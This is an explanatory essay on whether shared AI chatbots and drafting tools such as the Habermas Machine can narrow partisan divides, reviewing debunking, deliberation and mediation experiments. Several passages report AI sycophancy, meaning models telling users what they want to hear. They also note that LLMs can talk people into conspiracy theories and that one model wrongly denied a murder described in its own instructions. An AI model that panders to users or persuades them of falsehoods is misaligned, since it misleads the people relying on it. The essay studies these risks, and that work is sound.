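# Can one shared AI intermediary create common ground between polarized groups?

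## What would it mean for one AI to stand between opposed groups?

Members of opposed political groups often get their news from different places, but many of them now ask the same few AI systems questions. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which learn from huge amounts of text and write in ordinary language. A system is a shared intermediary when both sides of a political divide use it to get information, draft joint statements or select what they read. Some writers hope that shared intermediaries will give divided societies more common ground, while others worry that they will spread the same mistakes to everyone.

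A dispute from early 2026 illustrates how this works in practice. On January 7, Jonathan Ross, an agent of the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis while she was driving her SUV. Video came out the same day. Paul Graham, an investor who criticizes President Trump but is respected by many on the tech right, commented on the killing on X and drew angry replies. Some people in the thread asked Grok, the xAI chatbot that X users can call into a conversation, whether Good had been trying to run Ross over. The former Vox writer Dylan Matthews reports in *Pro-social media* that Grok answered no, and that in another reply it judged the use of lethal force unjustified. He adds that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers, with perhaps a few more caveats. So a Democrat who was sure Good was driving away and a Republican who was sure she was driving at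 the agent could ask the same chatbot, or two different ones, and get much the same answer.

A camera can record whether a car is turning away, but whether the agent was justified in shooting also depends on the law and on how much risk an officer should have to bear. People can agree on everything the video shows and still disagree about whether the shooting was justified. Grok gave a verdict on both questions. Matthews treats the replies as agreement about "what is depicted in this picture", which fits the question about the car much better than the one about justification.

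### What the two sides might come to share

"Polarization" can mean two things. Issue polarization is the distance between groups in what they believe or want. On a single factual question, one can measure it as a belief gap, the difference between the two groups' average beliefs. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust between groups, whatever their views on issues. Pollsters often measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards the other party from 0 to 100.

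Disagreement over issues and hostility between groups can change independently. The historian Stephen Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, mentions that Democrats and Republicans have found common ground in their hatred of AI data centers, which made news because they agree on so little else. Their agreement on that issue doesn't show that they have come to like each other. An audit by Milli and colleagues (2024), quoted in Asia Times, found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side more than a chronological feed did. A feed that stopped amplifying such posts might reduce hostility without changing anyone's view on taxes.

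"Common ground" is just as loose a term. It can mean facts that both groups accept, such as which way Good's car was moving. It can also mean a statement that both endorse, such as that ICE agents should wear body cameras, or a decision that both will live with, such as giving the investigation to a particular prosecutor. Groups can have one of these without the others. They may accept the same account of the shooting and want opposite immigration policies. They may accept the same prosecutor without agreeing on the facts, because each expects the findings to prove it right. And they may all sign a statement because it leaves out whatever they disagree about.

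### Answering, drafting and selecting

An AI can stand between opposed groups by answering people's questions, as Grok did in the thread about Good. If an answer convinces both sides, they accept some of the same facts.

When drafting, the AI uses what members of each group have written to produce a text meant to win support from all of them. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes projects that use LLMs to summarise people's views and then aggregate them, either to find consensus or to do well on some measure of collective support. These are different goals. If two parties are the same size, a statement supported by 95% of one and 45% of the other has 70% support overall, but most of the second party hasn't endorsed it.

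In selecting, people do the writing and the system chooses which posts, comments or corrections others see. Bridging-based ranking favours content that gets good ratings from people who usually disagree, rather than content with the most support. In Community Notes, the main working example, users of X write corrections to posts, and an algorithm shows the ones that raters across the political divide find helpful.

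An AI's role matters because it affects where errors enter. If the AI answers questions, people may simply believe a wrong answer. If it drafts a statement for a group, the draft may misstate what the group thinks, but members can read it and refuse to sign. A ranking algorithm can pass on a false claim that both sides like, even though it writes nothing false itself.

### Same company, same model or same answer

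Two people who "share" an AI may be using different products from the same company, and those products can perform differently. Google, for example, runs both the chatbot Gemini and the AI summaries above its search results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested popular chatbots and search engines on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026).

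People who use the same model may still get different answers, because it may adjust its replies to what it knows or infers about the user (personalization) or tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which this pandering is worst for people torn between what they think is right and what they want to be right.

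Conversely, different companies' models can give the same answer, as they did about the shooting in Minneapolis. Matthews attributes this to their training, which uses the same basic method on very similar text. Whether people come to accept the same facts, or the same mistakes, depends on whether they get the same answer, not on which company's model gives it. Checking Grok against Claude may not be an independent check, since models with similar training tend to go wrong on the same questions.

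### The argument from television

Matthews sorts communication technologies into two families. Diverging technologies give people access to a greater number and variety of accounts of the world, and their sense of reality splits. His classic case is the printing press, which spread Protestant ideas and let scholars compare texts and see that they contradicted each other. Social media is the modern case. Converging technologies do the opposite, and his best example is American network television from the 1950s to the 1990s. In the mid-1960s, according to Nielsen research he cites, 90% of the televisions in use at the dinner hour were showing one of the three network newscasts. Being different helps a channel that has dozens of rivals, but it does little for one that has only two, so the three newscasts came to resemble each other, and viewers of every party got roughly the same news.

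Matthews thinks LLMs are more like television than social media. A social media feed picks items to suit each user, whereas a chatbot behaves much the same for everyone until the user gives it instructions or context, and few people give it much. He also cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was asking for something, rather than producing a text or completing a task.

The philosopher Dan Williams built on this in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (March 3, 2026), which argues that people will converge towards expert opinion. In his view, social media moved influence from experts to the general public, and LLMs are "a technocratising force" that moves it back (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). This is partly because companies that want to sell expert-level intelligence to everyone lose money and reputation if their product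 is partisan or false. Williams also expects LLMs to persuade better than human experts do. According to the news site Hvylya, he stresses that they can take a user through complex evidence, address that user's particular doubts and stay polite throughout.

Later in March, John Burn-Murdoch made a similar case in the *Financial Times*. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he says radio and television were left to elites and experts because they were expensive to run, while the lower cost of using the printing press and TikTok gave outsiders access.

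Matthews's claim could be true without Williams's being true, since everyone might get the same answers without those answers matching what experts think. Whether they match depends a good deal on AI companies' incentives, which commentators disagree about. Alex Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, sides with Williams, arguing that AI companies build primarily for lawyers, bankers and consultants, who need accuracy. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, argue that a free product funded by advertising makes money by capturing attention, which is how social media went wrong. Both accounts are plausible, but they describe different customers. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions to businesses has reasons to make its chatbot accurate that a company funded by advertising may lack, and most people with a political question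 are not asking it on behalf of a business.

Neither of the two original essays offers much evidence. Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and, as Hvylya reports, gives his own extensive use of LLMs as his strongest reason for believing it. Matthews offers a striking anecdote and a historical analogy. His main doubt is about sycophancy, which he suspects affects a minority of users after very long exchanges, though he says he doesn't know.

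### What the television consensus left out

Matthews also draws a warning from the analogy. The networks leaned heavily on official sources and made views outside a narrow range look illegitimate. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later, after the mood of the country had changed, Smith could say the same things on air without trouble. The picture of the world that Americans shared in 1961 was slanted on this issue.

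Mihm turns this into an objection in a September 2026 column. He agrees that chatbots may reverse polarization, and compares them to Walter Cronkite, the CBS anchor who ended his broadcasts with "And that's the way it is". But he expects a new groupthink. He argues that LLMs produce the most likely answer given their training data, so they drift to the middle and favour conventional wisdom over minority views, some of which will turn out to be right.

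That account of the mechanism is too simple, because companies train their models further after the first pass through all that text and increasingly connect them to other sources. *Chatbots* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) covers a talk by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who credits growing reliability to tools that search the web, retrieve documents and analyze data. Companies therefore partly choose which views a chatbot's answers reflect, and they could choose differently. The middle that Mihm describes also differs from the expert opinion that Williams describes. When most people are wrong about a question and specialists are right, an LLM cannot agree with both.

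These corrections don't remove the worry. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a summary of research, reports that six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it was presented as existing, but backed the same trade-off only about 34% of the time when it was presented as new. If that holds up, the chatbots share a bias toward existing policy that is unrelated to left and right, and comparing them with one another would not reveal it. Expert opinion doesn't offer full protection either. Hvylya quotes Williams conceding that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", and that LLMs might reduce the diversity of views in society.

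An AI can bring two groups closer together without bringing them closer to the truth. Suppose that 50% of the people ICE arrests in some month have a criminal conviction, and that Democrats guess 40% on average and Republicans 60%. Both groups ask the same AI and move halfway towards its answer. If the AI answers 50%, they end up at 45% and 55%, closer to each other and to the truth. If it answers 90%, they end up at 65% and 75%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 in both cases, so someone who measured only the gap would judge them equally successful. But in the second case both groups end up further from the truth than they started. Both guesses are also now too high, so an argument between the groups is less likely to expose their mistakes than when one guessed too low and the other too high.

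### How many people ask

None of this matters much unless people take political questions to AI. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used AI to research their midterm ballots and even to decide whom to vote for. Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on the question asked.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has the best recent figures. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in an August 2026 survey, 3% of US adults said they get news from chatbots often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on an October survey of 5,273 adults, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the coming elections. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries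 in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) covers the AI summaries that appear above search results, which far more people see.

| What US adults told Pew in 2026 | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| See AI summaries in search results at least sometimes | 77% | Eddy |
| Use chatbots at all | about half | Van Green |
| Use chatbots to search for information | 42% | Kotran |
| Get news from chatbots, even if rarely | 35% | Haner |
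| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% | Haner |
| Use chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% | Van Green |
| Prefer chatbots as their way of getting news | 1% | Haner |

One organisation produced all of these numbers, so most of the spread must come from the questions. In the same August survey, 35% get news from chatbots if "rarely" counts, and 15% do if it doesn't. Wording matters too. Someone who asks a chatbot whether tariffs raise prices may not think of the answer as news, and would not report it as election information either. Asking a chatbot also differs from seeing a search summary, which appears whether or not the reader wanted one. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, which Kotran cites, measures something different again, since it counts people worldwide who use ChatGPT for any purpose.

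By any of the narrower measures, chatbots are far from the position the network newscasts held, even allowing for the difference between Nielsen's count of televisions in use and Pew's count of adults. But their use is growing. The share of adults who get news from them at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in a year. Narayanan thinks they could become a default source of facts within a decade, though he does not consider it inevitable. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is more sceptical and expects most people to go on consuming little political news, with or without AI. The AI most likely to reach such people on a political matter is probably the summary above a search result, which did worse than the chatbots in the NPR and NewsGuard test.

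## Can a conversation with an AI bring both sides closer to the facts?

A shared answer creates common ground only if people on both sides come to believe it. Since 2024, several experiments have found that a few minutes of conversation with an LLM considerably lowers belief in conspiracy theories, which look like the hardest beliefs to change with facts. Earlier attempts at debunking mostly had small effects, and psychologists have often argued that evidence makes little difference because these beliefs meet a need for certainty or control, or mark membership of a group. The LLM experiments measured change in individuals, and it takes several further steps to get from there to Democrats and Republicans agreeing on the facts.

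### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) first asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant then rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The analysis left out people who gave a rating below 50 or whose theory was not really a conspiracy theory.

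Everyone else exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which took about eight minutes. For a random 60%, the researchers gave the model the person's theory, reasons and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. The other 40%, the control group, chatted with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats make better companions than dogs. Then everyone rated the same sentence again.

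In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief also fell on topics that divide the parties, such as fraud in the 2020 election (10.6 points) and the COVID-19 pandemic (11.8 points). When the researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment after 10 days and two months, they found no sign that the effect had faded. Most people still believed their theory, but with less confidence. About 27% of the debunking group in the first experiment ended up below 50, against 2% of the control group.

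Persuasion helps only if the AI is right, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to check 128 claims from sample conversations on 11 kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true and one misleading, and found no liberal or conservative slant. The high accuracy may partly reflect the topics, since most of these theories are old and people have written a great deal about what is wrong with them.

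A few participants, 1.2%, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret drug experiments. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, but with so few people the confidence interval is wide, from −39 to +52. The difference from the false theories was still statistically significant, so the model does not seem to have talked people out of true and false theories alike.

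### Facts, or faith in the machine?

People might change their minds because the AI gives them good evidence, because it is patient and polite, or because they think of machines as neutral. The reason matters for a shared intermediary, since people who defer to an AI will accept its mistakes as readily as its correct claims.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the original set-up at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

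| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the model to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the model to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the instruction to avoid evidence clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy for victims, which had little effect. The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so politeness or apparent neutrality may still contribute. The instruction also removed specific facts, citations and other elements all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

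In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to each person's theory. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. So someone who reads just one AI reply could get most of the benefit if the reply addresses their own reasons. The summary above a search result is usually based on only a few typed words, which may reveal little about those reasons.

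Whether people think they are talking to an AI seems to matter little. Costello and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Boissin and others found beliefs fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Trust in AI makes some difference. In data pooled from three experiments with 2,594 people, each step up a seven-point scale of trust added about 2 points to the effect, but even people with fairly low trust moved by about 11 points.

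This suggests that people respond more to what the AI tells them than to what they think the AI is. But LLMs can also argue people into conspiracy theories, so the claims that persuade people aren't always true.

### Changing a belief without changing a feeling

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on theories with deep roots in prejudice. Their 1,224 participants, all American adults, each endorsed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Talking to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which explained why the theories were wrong, lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with a chat about working from home. It lowered belief by 9.3 points compared with a short notice that only told people their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

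The researchers also asked participants to rate how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. On average, the debunking conversation did not significantly change these ratings, but it raised them by about 7 points among the 266 people who had started below 50. Most participants held an antisemitic theory without reporting a low opinion of Jews, so their ratings had less room to improve. This suggests that correcting people's beliefs about their political opponents may do little to change how they feel about those opponents, except perhaps among the people who dislike them most.

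About half of the change in belief remained after a month. Much of the apparent fading came from a drop in the control group's average belief. In the debunking group, average belief fell from 82 to 67 and had risen only to 70 a month later.

### When the facts are still coming in

Political quarrels are often about something that has just happened, such as the shooting of Renee Good. An LLM cannot have learned about such an event in training, and investigators may not know much about it either. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried debunking under these conditions after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, and again after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

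The Trump shooting is an especially useful case because Democrats and Republicans had different theories about it. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper mentions Democrats who believed the shooting was staged and Republicans who suspected that insiders were behind it. In a national survey that Costello and colleagues cite, 50% of Americans had heard within a week that the attempt was staged, and 38% had heard that Democratic operatives planned it. Only 11% believed the first story and 12% the second.

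The first experiment ran between 3 and 11 days after the shooting, and the second ran between 6 and 8 days after Kirk's death. The analysis covers people whose written answers showed at least a possible belief in a conspiracy, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second. Half the participants had at least five rounds of conversation with a Google Gemini model that tried to debunk their theory. A quarter read a fact-checked list of what was known, and a quarter debated cats and dogs with the model.

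Both events happened after the models were trained, so the researchers compiled facts from major news organizations and put them into the model's instructions. These facts covered what was established, which rumours reporters had already refuted, and which questions were still open, such as the gunman's motive. In the Trump experiment, they were the model's only source on the event. In the Kirk experiment, the model could also search the web to check facts.

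This is much more help than a chatbot would get from someone who just asked what had happened. Even so, in 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini wrongly told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered, even though its instructions described the murder. Only seven of these conversations involved people in the main analysis, and leaving them out hardly changed the immediate results.

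Compared with the chat about pets, the conversation with the AI lowered participants' belief in their own theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk shooting, roughly half the effect on older theories. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. In the Kirk experiment, the list matched the fact base almost word for word, so most of the effect probably came from applying the facts to each person's theory or from the model's insistence, rather than from the facts alone. This fits the earlier finding that one tailored message produces most of the effect of a conversation.

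The model also adapted to how much was known. After the Trump shooting, when there was little information about the gunman, it relied less on facts and reasoning than in conversations about older theories, and more often urged people to wait for evidence. Participants became less sure of a conspiracy but did not trust the official explanation more, perhaps because there hardly was one. After Kirk's death, when more was known, participants' trust in the official explanation rose by about 5 points. So a Democrat and a Republican who both gave up their theories about the Trump shooting may have come to share only the view that nobody knew yet. That is still common ground, and it may be all the evidence supports in the first week.

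It is less clear whether the effect lasts, because participants were later asked about new events rather than the same theories. Two months after the first experiment, following a second attempt on Trump's life, 270 of the original believers answered a new survey. Those who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of the other believers of expecting that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth.

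The Kirk experiment had a larger follow-up, with 872 people, about a month later. It found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants returned. These weaker results deserve more weight because the researchers registered their plan in advance for the Kirk study but not for the Trump study. The conversation in the Kirk study also had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low.

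### From believers who moved to groups that converge

These experiments mostly asked each person to rate their own theory. For example, a Democrat may become 7 points less sure that Trump staged the shooting, and a Republican 7 points less sure that Democrats planned it. The average fall is 7 points, but without the other party's ratings of each claim, we can't tell whether the AI brought the two parties' beliefs closer together.

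To measure that gap, researchers would need people from both parties to rate the same claim, including people who never believed it. In the study of unfolding events, all participants rated some of the same statements, such as the claim that there was "a cover-up or conspiracy". But two people who both answer 70 may suspect culprits on opposite sides.

The effect on the gap between the parties could be small, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20% of Democrats believe the shooting was staged and rate the claim at 70, while the other 80% rate it at 10. Among Republicans, only 5% believe it, with the same ratings. The party averages are then 22 and 13, a gap of 9 points. If every believer in both parties talks to the AI and drops by 7 points, the gap shrinks to just under 8. Even a worthwhile effect on believers barely changes the averages, because most members of both parties didn't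 believe the claim to begin with.

The gap can also grow. Call the weight that people give to the AI's answer, compared with their own view, their reliance, *r*, where 0 means that they ignore the answer and 1 that they adopt it completely. Then:

new belief = (1 − *r*) × old belief + *r* × the AI's answer

If both parties hear the same answer and have the same *r*, the gap shrinks to (1 − *r*) times its old size, whether the answer is right or wrong. If they differ in *r*, it may not shrink at all. In the earlier example, Democrats guess that 40% of the people ICE arrests have a criminal conviction, and Republicans guess 60%. Suppose the true figure is 30% and the AI gives it. Democrats move halfway, to 35%, while Republicans ignore the AI and stay at 60%. The gap grows from 20 points to 25, even though Democrats have become more accurate and Republicans no less accurate.

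None of the debunking studies found a reliable difference between the effects on Republicans and Democrats. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the estimated effect was 4.5 points smaller among Republicans than among Democrats, and in the Trump experiment it tended to be smaller the more Republican the participant was. Either difference could be due to chance. But the researchers designed these experiments to detect an overall effect, which takes far fewer people than detecting a difference between parties, so the results can't rule out a difference large enough to matter.

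### A test that measured the party gap

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, come closer to ordinary use because they did not tell the models to persuade anyone. They used the deliberative poll as a standard for judging whether an AI influences people's opinions in a good way. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and then give their opinions again. They argue that if talking to an AI shifts opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is benign.

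The study used 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. Each of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed a set of the proposals for about ten minutes, and the rest talked about travel.

Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, and the chats about travel showed no such pattern. But the parties did not converge. In those polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale. After the AI conversations, it was 0.03 points larger, a negligible change. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, but the increase was not clearly different from the control group's.

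These results are compatible. If Democrats and Republicans both move half a point towards ranked-choice voting, the average shifts, as it might in a deliberative poll, but the gap between them does not change.

Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since a chatbot may agree with its user more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. Perhaps the polls worked because people met their opponents, or because everyone read the same balanced materials, whereas in a chat each person chooses what to ask. Half of the topics were about chatbots, and the parties may not have disagreed much about those to begin with.

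The six models moved opinion in much the same way, as Matthews would expect, but the party gap did not shrink. Similar answers from different companies' models are therefore not enough to make groups converge. However, these were opinions on policy, not beliefs about facts.

### Chatbots built to reduce polarization

Walter (2025) targeted polarization directly in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*. The study asked 811 Americans how much the US should support Ukraine, on a seven-point scale from ending all support to doing whatever it takes. GPT-4o then tried to move them to the midpoint, which was keeping support at its current level. This reduced issue polarization, measured as distance from the midpoint, by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot, and some of the effect remained a month later. Part of the difference may have come from the control,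 because Walter had told that chatbot to make people more confident in their existing opinion.

In a second experiment, on immigration, GPT-4o did no better than paid human persuaders or a plain list of arguments. Each reduced polarization by about 10 percentage points from its starting level. Feelings changed less than opinions. Most measures of affective polarization hardly changed in the first experiment, and in the second, participants did not give significantly more money to someone who disagreed with them.

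Walter's chatbot did bring people closer together, but its instructions contained one set of arguments for drawing conservatives to the centre and another for drawing liberals there. Fact-checking makes each set accurate, but the two sides still hear different parts of the truth. The centre was the middle of a scale that the researcher wrote, not a position derived from the facts, and a different scale would have put it elsewhere.

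Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, had a chatbot argue against whichever extreme view the participant held, so here too opponents heard opposite arguments. Participants' views became less extreme across two experiments with 1,035 Americans. When the chatbot also acknowledged their view and asked questions, they felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them. *Beyond argumentation* describes a chatbot that asks people to spell out the arguments for their own position. This also moderated extreme positions in two experiments with 5,000 participants, and it increased donations across party lines. People can apparently become less extreme by thinking harder about what they already believe, without a shared source of facts.

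Affective polarization can fall even when people don't change their minds about policy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 posed as a Democrat or a Republican who either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue. Among 1,983 partisans, affective polarization was about 5 points lower after a chat with a member of the other party who agreed with them than after a chat with a member of their own party who agreed with them. Chatting with a member of their own party who disagreed with them also lowered it, by 3 points, but mainly because participants felt less warmly towards their own party. Participants' positions on the issue hardly changed. Almost all of these effects had disappeared after a month.

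*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) covers a different kind of fact, what the other side thinks. In one of its five studies, 500 partisans talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o playing a typical member of the other party. Before the chat, Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying green products. Afterwards their estimates were more accurate, and warmth towards the other party rose by about 4 points out of 100 among all participants.

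The chatbot wasn't accurate either. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and the simulated one 3.1. But that was closer to the truth than the Democrats' guess, so Democrats learned something from it. Republicans had started out nearly right about Democrats and gained less. People can learn from a biased source when their own beliefs are even less accurate, but have little to learn from it when they are already nearly right. In another of the five studies, with 1,104 Democrats, most of the warmth had faded within a week.

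### Who took part, and who would

Nearly everyone in these experiments was an American adult paid to take part in online studies. They agreed to a survey and were then given a debunking chatbot, whereas outside a study people would have to choose to open one. In their 2024 paper, Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed believers would do so, and they leave open whether the method works on people active in conspiracy groups. Even among the volunteers in the Trump experiment, 32 quit the debunking conversation, compared with 3 who quit the one about pets, which started with half as many participants. The researchers counted those who quit as unchanged.

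People also avoid political opponents, though they mind an artificial one less. Lira Luttges and colleagues let partisans choose between a three-minute conversation about immigration and some time spent reflecting on their own death. They would accept almost ten minutes of thinking about death to avoid talking to a human opponent, and five minutes to avoid an AI opponent. That is a real advantage for AI, but partisans still don't seem eager to have the conversation.

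Unlike an ordinary assistant, most of the chatbots were also told to debunk false beliefs, move people to the centre or speak for the other party. A model told only to inform was just as good at debunking as one told to persuade, but it still addressed a specific false belief that the researchers had asked the person to write down. Someone using ChatGPT at home may never mention the belief, or may ask only for evidence in its favour.

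None of these trials gave Democrats and Republicans the same ordinary assistant, without special instructions, and measured how far apart they were on the same factual question before and after. *DeliberationBench* comes closest, but its questions were about policies. A trial of factual beliefs would have to include people who started out right as well as wrong, let some participants choose whether to use the assistant, and compare both parties' answers with the truth as well as with each other.

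## Can an AI write a statement that opposed groups both accept?

People who disagree about the facts may still accept the same written statement. Human mediators sometimes hear each party in private and then propose wording that everyone might sign. An LLM can read the same opinions and draft many versions in seconds. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German theorist of democracy and public debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

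### How the Habermas Machine works

Participants work in groups of about five and never speak to one another. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, about 65 words on average.
2. An LLM uses all the opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
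4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners, usually four.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the chosen statement. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. Everyone chooses between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

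Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an LLM from 2022. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on how earlier participants had ranked statements. That training mattered more than size. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model, predicted people's rankings less accurately than the second model when the researchers simply prompted it to.

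The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others wins. If none does, the rule uses the sizes of the victories to find a winner. Near-copies of a statement don't split the vote, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates. But if three people out of five have the same favourite, it wins however much the other two dislike it, so the vote alone can't ensure that both sides accept the result. The minority has to rely on its own critiques and on the model to write candidates with broad appeal.

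### One group on compulsory voting

*habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, summarizes a session from the paper's supplement in which five people wrote their opinions on whether voting should be compulsory. Because the researchers were comparing four versions of the system, only one of the four statements the group voted on came from the complete version, and the group chose that one. The statement mentioned possible benefits of compulsory voting but mostly opposed it, and proposed that the government encourage people to vote without coercing them, which none of the five had suggested.

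The critiques led to only minor changes. This time the winning statement came from a version that skipped the simulated election. By the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people who don't vote. The fifth, who had stopped taking part during the critique stage, still disagreed. The compromise offered something to people who wanted higher turnout, but one side won on the question the group had been asked.

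### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

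The AI did modestly better than the human mediators, who were amateurs drawn from the same pool as the other participants. A professional might have done better. A separate panel of 155 people found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the AI needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

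The critiques also helped. In the three main rounds of testing, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer whichever statement they see last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements came from a system without access to the critiques. Participants preferred the revisions that used the critiques.

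### Did the groups end up less divided?

People may endorse a statement without changing their minds, so the researchers also asked participants for their position on each question before and after the session. They measured group agreement as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, and if one person in the minority switches sides, it scores 60.

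Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, roughly as much as if one person had changed sides in one in five groups and nobody else had moved. In the first main round of testing, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. Groups also converged in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, so human mediators may have had a similar effect, and a good joint statement may matter more than who writes it. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

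In *DeliberationBench*, Democrats and Republicans who each talked to a chatbot did not move closer together. The Habermas Machine might do better because it includes other people's reasons in the text it writes. But its results measure agreement within small groups, not the gap between rival parties. In about 23% of the main rounds, the group had no initial disagreement.

### What the minority gained and lost

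When members started out on different sides, the majority grew more often (in 29% to 32% of rounds) than the minority (in 20% to 26%).

The wording of the statements, by contrast, moved toward the minority. The researchers converted each opinion and statement into numbers that represent its meaning, and placed it on a line between "no" and "yes". From these positions, they estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statement. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers suggest that the minority had more to criticize because the first draft appealed to the majority.

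So the minority got more than its share of the text, while the majority won over more people. The measure is rough, since where a person's written opinion falls on the line explains only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions. Giving the smaller side extra weight makes sense if the aim is a statement that both sides accept, because the minority may refuse to sign a text that exactly reflects each side's size.

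### Nine questions for a representative sample

Most participants came from an online research platform, so the researchers also tested the system on 200 people who together matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Every group discussed the same nine questions in three weekly sessions in April and May 2023. Agreement within groups rose again, and on five of the questions, opinion across the whole sample moved in a consistent direction.

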